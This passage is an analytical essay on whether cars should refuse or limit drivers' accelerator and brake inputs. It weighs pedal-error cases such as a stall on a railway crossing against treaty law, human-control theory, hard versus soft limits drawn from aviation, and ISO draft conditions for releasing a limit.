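The case is harder when a driver accelerates to escape an attacker with a hammer who is standing in front of the car. Blocking the accelerator leaves the driver within reach of the hammer and could get the driver killed, but the car can't tell an attacker from a stranger asking for help, so obeying the pedal could kill an innocent person. If the road behind is clear, a system that limits power only toward the obstacle would let the driver reverse away.

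A defender of the asymmetry can reply that a rule only has to work on average when the car can't recognize the exceptions, and that shop windows and parked cars are far more common than trains. This is fair, but it supports the rule only as a default. The case for the rule weakens when the car has evidence of an exception, such as its own speed.

The reply is also a stronger argument for limiting the power than for cutting it off. At a sixth of normal acceleration, the car on the crossing would clear the track in 4.9 seconds, with about a second to spare. The same limit would make a mistaken press in a parking space much less dangerous.

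### The person responsible must be in command

1. Anyone who answers for a car's driving must be able to command the car.
2. Unless an automated driving system is driving, that person is the driver.
3. Therefore the car must obey the driver's pedals, or at least let the driver override a refusal.

International law contains a version of this argument. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every driver to be able to control the vehicle at all times, and its Article 13 adds that drivers must have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances". Smith, in *New Technologies and Old Treaties*, points out that another major road convention also contains such requirements. It dates from 1949 and is the only one of the two that Japan and the United States have joined.

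Taken literally, the rule seems to forbid a car from refusing any driver input. Carmakers worried that it might even conflict with ordinary driver assistance. OICA's *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013) proposed wording to set limits for automated systems.

Under an amendment that took effect in 2016, a system that influences how a vehicle is driven is compatible with the treaty if it meets the relevant international vehicle regulations, or if the driver can override it or switch it off.

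The convention therefore doesn't guarantee that a driver's input is final. A pedal-error system approved under UN Regulation No. 175 can comply through that approval, even if the driver can't override the system while it is refusing a pedal input. An off switch may satisfy the other condition, but it is little help to a driver in the six seconds before a train arrives.

Since July 2022, the convention has also covered cars that drive themselves. Under the new Article 34 *bis*, an automated driving system can satisfy the requirement that a moving vehicle have a driver if it complies with national technical rules and national law on its use (Officiële Bekendmakingen, 2021). The United Nations said the change lets member countries allow responsible use of such systems on conditions they accept.

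If the automated system does the driving and its manufacturer is responsible for the result, a passenger who presses a pedal has a weaker claim to control the car than a driver does. UN News (2026) reports that new global rules for these systems, adopted in June, require them to drive at least as well as a competent human. A UN official expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

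Even in an ordinary car, a driver's authority is of little use without time to act. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, doubt that it's wise to blame people for an accident just because they had full authority, if they had almost no time to use it. They think safety sometimes requires the machine to take over on its own initiative. A driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake can't use their authority over the car to stop it.

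Supporters of driver authority can accept this and still insist that whoever has control should also bear responsibility. If software blocks a correct pedal press and a train hits the car, the driver shouldn't be held responsible. Courts can divide fault between driver and manufacturer, as the jury did in *Benavides*, but a driver would struggle to prove that the software blocked the press if the car didn't record it.

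That reply works better for drivers than for anyone else. In the Katy crash, holding the driver responsible afterwards could not help the woman inside the house. People outside the car need a limit on driver inputs that takes effect before a crash.

### A mistaken press isn't what the driver wants

1. Drivers should control their cars because the car should do what they are trying to do.
2. A driver who hits the accelerator while trying to brake is trying to stop.
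3. Therefore refusing that press can give the driver more control, not less.

Two philosophers, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, developed a theory that helps explain this apparent paradox. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they set two conditions for people to remain in control of a machine that acts by itself:

- *Tracking:* the machine responds to people's relevant reasons for acting and to the relevant facts around it.
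- *Tracing:* at least one person involved in designing or using the machine understands what it can do, and understands that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

When a driver presses the wrong pedal and the car surges, the car follows the driver's input but fails to track the driver's reason for it. A car that cuts the power comes closer to doing what the driver wanted, but it must still meet the tracing condition, which requires someone at the manufacturer to understand when the software will misread a driver and to accept responsibility for those errors.

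Current technology cannot determine a driver's true intentions, according to *Intelligent transport systems* (2025), a specification for pedal-error systems from the International Organization for Standardization. The specification uses a fast, deep press near an obstacle as a sign of error, but the driver's press on the railway crossing would look much the same.

Designers could also interpret "what the driver wants" so broadly that it covers almost anything. Most drivers want to arrive safely, so a designer could describe a car that refused to overtake as serving their wishes. The argument would then justify overruling deliberate decisions as well as pedal errors.

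Under a narrower test, the car may refuse a pedal press if the driver, on learning a moment later which pedal it was, would agree that it was a mistake. This lets the car overrule a driver who hit the accelerator while reaching for the brake, but not one who decided to overtake, even if that decision was poor. The car still has to estimate how likely a mistake is, and the harm of guessing wrong determines how high that likelihood must be before it refuses.

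Some presses fall between the two. The drivers in Smith's videos who deliberately accelerated into a stationary car did not want to hit anything, and would probably have been glad if their own car had refused to accelerate. By contrast, if the Katy driver deliberately floored the accelerator, his intention gives no reason to refuse it, so the case for stopping him would have to rest on the danger to other people.

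Driving-simulator experiments suggest that drivers care about this distinction. Inagaki and two colleagues tested systems that made no errors about the traffic or the driver. Inagaki and Sheridan report that drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They were less willing to accept a system that blocked a dangerous lane change, although it prevented more accidents than a warning did.

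Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people welcome help with something they failed to do but resist a machine that forbids what they want to do. A refused accelerator press could produce either reaction, since a driver who meant to brake may be grateful, while one trying to climb a curb will see only an obstruction. The experiments didn't test pedal errors, so drivers could react differently to real systems.

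### Drivers need to know what the car will do

1. Drivers can plan safely only if they can predict how the car will respond to the pedals.
2. They can predict a simple, fixed rule more easily than software that weighs many signals.
3. Therefore a fixed rule may be safer, even if the software makes fewer errors.

For example, suppose the software wrongly refuses 10 of every 10,000 deliberate hard presses near an obstacle, while a fixed limit on power within 1.5 meters of any obstacle affects 50. Drivers who know about the fixed limit can leave more room or choose another route. If more than 80 percent of the 50 did so, the limit would surprise fewer than 10.

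In *Driving automation*, Young, Stanton and Harris (2007) compare systems that give the computer the final say with systems that give it to the human. They argue that when a car takes control with little feedback, drivers may struggle to understand how it works, and that some will distrust it while others will trust it too much.

Young and colleagues describe a Honda system that combined adaptive cruise control with lane keeping and switched between modes automatically. A driver might assume a protection was still active after the car changed to a mode without it. Software that blocks the accelerator in one parking space but not in the next could cause similar confusion.

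Most drivers will never have a car refuse a pedal input, so they have little chance to learn even a simple rule. Subaru's advice for a car stuck on a railway crossing is in the manual, where few people will look before they need it. Even a driver who knows the car will refuse may have no way off the tracks.

That objection is weaker if the rule covers how the refusal ends. A driver who has pressed the wrong pedal doesn't need to understand why the car cut the power, but the driver on the tracks needs to know how to restore it. Manufacturers could therefore use complicated software to detect mistakes but agree on one simple way to cancel a refusal, which driving instructors could teach.

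### Hard limits and soft limits

A limit on the driver can be hard or soft. A hard limit stays in force no matter what the driver does with the pedal, while a soft one resists at first but gives way if the driver persists. The terms come from aviation, and Young and colleagues apply them to cars.

Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft have hard limits that stop a pilot from stalling the plane or pulling more than 2.5 g. Boeing's 777 has soft limits, which a pilot can exceed by applying more force than normal to the controls. Young and colleagues describe a Boeing 747 that fell more than 30,000 feet in 1985. The pilots recovered with inputs that a hard limit would have blocked, although a hard limit might also have prevented the dive.

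They also counted major accidents over about 20 years. Of those they linked to a mismatch between people and automation, six involved Airbus aircraft and three involved Boeings. Of the rest, six involved Airbus aircraft and ten involved Boeings. They warn that the count doesn't adjust for how many of each company's planes were in service or how often they flew, so it's very weak evidence that soft limits are safer.

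The comparison between aircraft and cars is limited because, as Young and colleagues note, roads are much less controlled than airspace and drivers vary more than pilots. They favor hard limits for functions such as anti-lock brakes, which don't depend on what the driver is trying to achieve, and soft limits for most other driving tasks.

Their example of a risky hard limit is a system that stops a car from exceeding the speed limit. A driver who is overtaking and meets an oncoming car may need more power immediately, and finding an override switch would take too long. An accelerator that grew stiffer above the speed limit would let the driver push through. Opponents of this design considered that a defect, because any driver could speed by pressing harder.

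#### Why panic defeats a soft limit

Inagaki and Sheridan provide a simple way to compare the two designs, using a car that resists a dangerous lane change. Let *D* be the probability that the car correctly detects both the driver's action and the danger, and *B* the probability that the driver backs off on feeling the resistance. Then:

- a hard limit prevents the accident with probability *D*
- a soft limit prevents it with probability *D* × *B*

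If *D* is 90 percent and *B* is 70 percent, the hard limit prevents 90 percent of the accidents and the soft limit prevents 63 percent. Both interfere equally often with safe lane changes, but a driver can push through the soft limit and lose little. The soft limit is therefore better when false alarms are common and drivers usually back off when they are wrong.

With a pedal error, *B* could be close to zero. A driver changing lanes can feel the stiff steering wheel, check the mirror and reconsider, but a driver who has confused the pedals will probably just push harder. A soft limit then restores the power, as if the panicked driver were overriding it deliberately.

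A sustained press has the same weakness. It is useful evidence only if deliberate drivers hold the pedal down more often than mistaken ones do. Suppose a press is equally likely to be deliberate or mistaken. If 90 percent of both groups hold the pedal for three seconds, the car cannot use the hold to tell them apart. If 90 percent of deliberate drivers but only 45 percent of mistaken ones hold it that long, there is still a one-in-three chance that a three-second press is a mistake.

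#### Signals that could release the limit

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the final draft of the pedal-error specification, gives examples of conditions that could help a car avoid limiting a deliberate press of the accelerator. They include holding the pedal for three to five seconds, easing off slightly and pressing again, driving up a slope of 4 to 5 degrees, and having used the turn signal within the previous two seconds. Manufacturers can choose other conditions.

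The time limit is a compromise that can fail both drivers who mean to accelerate and drivers who press the accelerator by mistake. If the car on the crossing stays still until the limit ends, a three-second hold lets it clear the tracks one second before the train arrives, but a five-second hold makes it clear them one second too late. Even a five-second limit could return full power to a driver who was still trying to brake.

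Easing off the accelerator and pressing again is quicker than releasing it fully, but a frightened driver may do it by accident while pumping what they believe is the brake. A full release is safer under ISO's draft because it returns the system to standby instead of switching it off. Another fast, full press near the obstacle would trigger the limit again, while a gentler press could move the car.

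ISO's draft requires the system to act when the driver presses the pedal at least 90 percent of the way down at 400 percent per second or faster. It recommends lowering the pedal-speed threshold to 100 percent per second if the car can avoid unnecessary interventions. The 400 percent threshold would rarely block a driver who pressed again more gently, but would miss most mistakes like the ones Smith filmed.

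Requiring a tap on the brake might better distinguish drivers who mean to accelerate from those who have confused the pedals. After the car limits the power, the driver would lift off the accelerator, tap the brake and then accelerate. Someone who has confused the pedals can't complete the sequence without finding the brake, which would probably reveal the mistake. The accelerator would have to be fully up during the tap, because some of the mistaken drivers that Smith and colleagues studied pressed both pedals.

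Tapping the brake would take a practiced driver perhaps a second, leaving enough time to clear the crossing. It would not help a driver who had never heard of it, so the car would need to display the instruction immediately and still allow some movement in the meantime. Researchers would also have to test whether frightened drivers tap the brake and then return to the wrong pedal.

| Unwanted limit ends when the driver... | Deliberate driver | Driver on the wrong pedal |
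|---|---|---|
| presses harder | Natural and immediate | Very likely to do the same |
| holds the pedal for 3 to 5 seconds | Natural, but may take too long | May do the same |
| eases off slightly and presses again | Quick | May do it while pumping the "brake" |
| lifts off fully and presses gently | Quick, but has to know to do it | May move off again, but more slowly |
| lifts off, taps the brake and accelerates | Fairly quick, but has to know to do it | Must first find the real brake |
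| uses an off switch | Slow | Unlikely to do it by accident |

### The four arguments in the hard cases

The next table adds the shop window, hard braking and the Katy crash to the three invented cases. It shows what each argument implies in each case, assuming the car knows what is happening. A real car would have to infer the driver's intention and might not recognize the danger.

| Case | Stopping is safer | The responsible person commands | Mistakes aren't commands | Drivers must be able to predict the car |
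|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pedal in front of a shop window | Limit the power | Obey, or allow an override | Limit the power | Apply the same limit near every obstacle |
| Accelerating off a railway crossing | Obey, because stopping is deadlier here | Obey | Obey | Obey, or end the limit on a signal drivers know |
| Accelerating away from a truck | Obey, because slowing is riskier here | Obey | Obey | Never limit power at highway speed |
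| Braking hard with a truck close behind | Obey, unless braking would cause the crash | Obey | Obey if the driver meant to brake | Always obey the brake |
| Accelerating toward an attacker | No clear answer | Obey, and the driver answers for any injury | Obey | Treat the attacker like any pedestrian, with a known way to end the limit |
| Flooring the accelerator toward a house, as in Katy | Limit the power and brake | Obey, and the driver answers for the crash | Limit the power only if the driver didn't mean to press | Limit the power only under a rule drivers already know |
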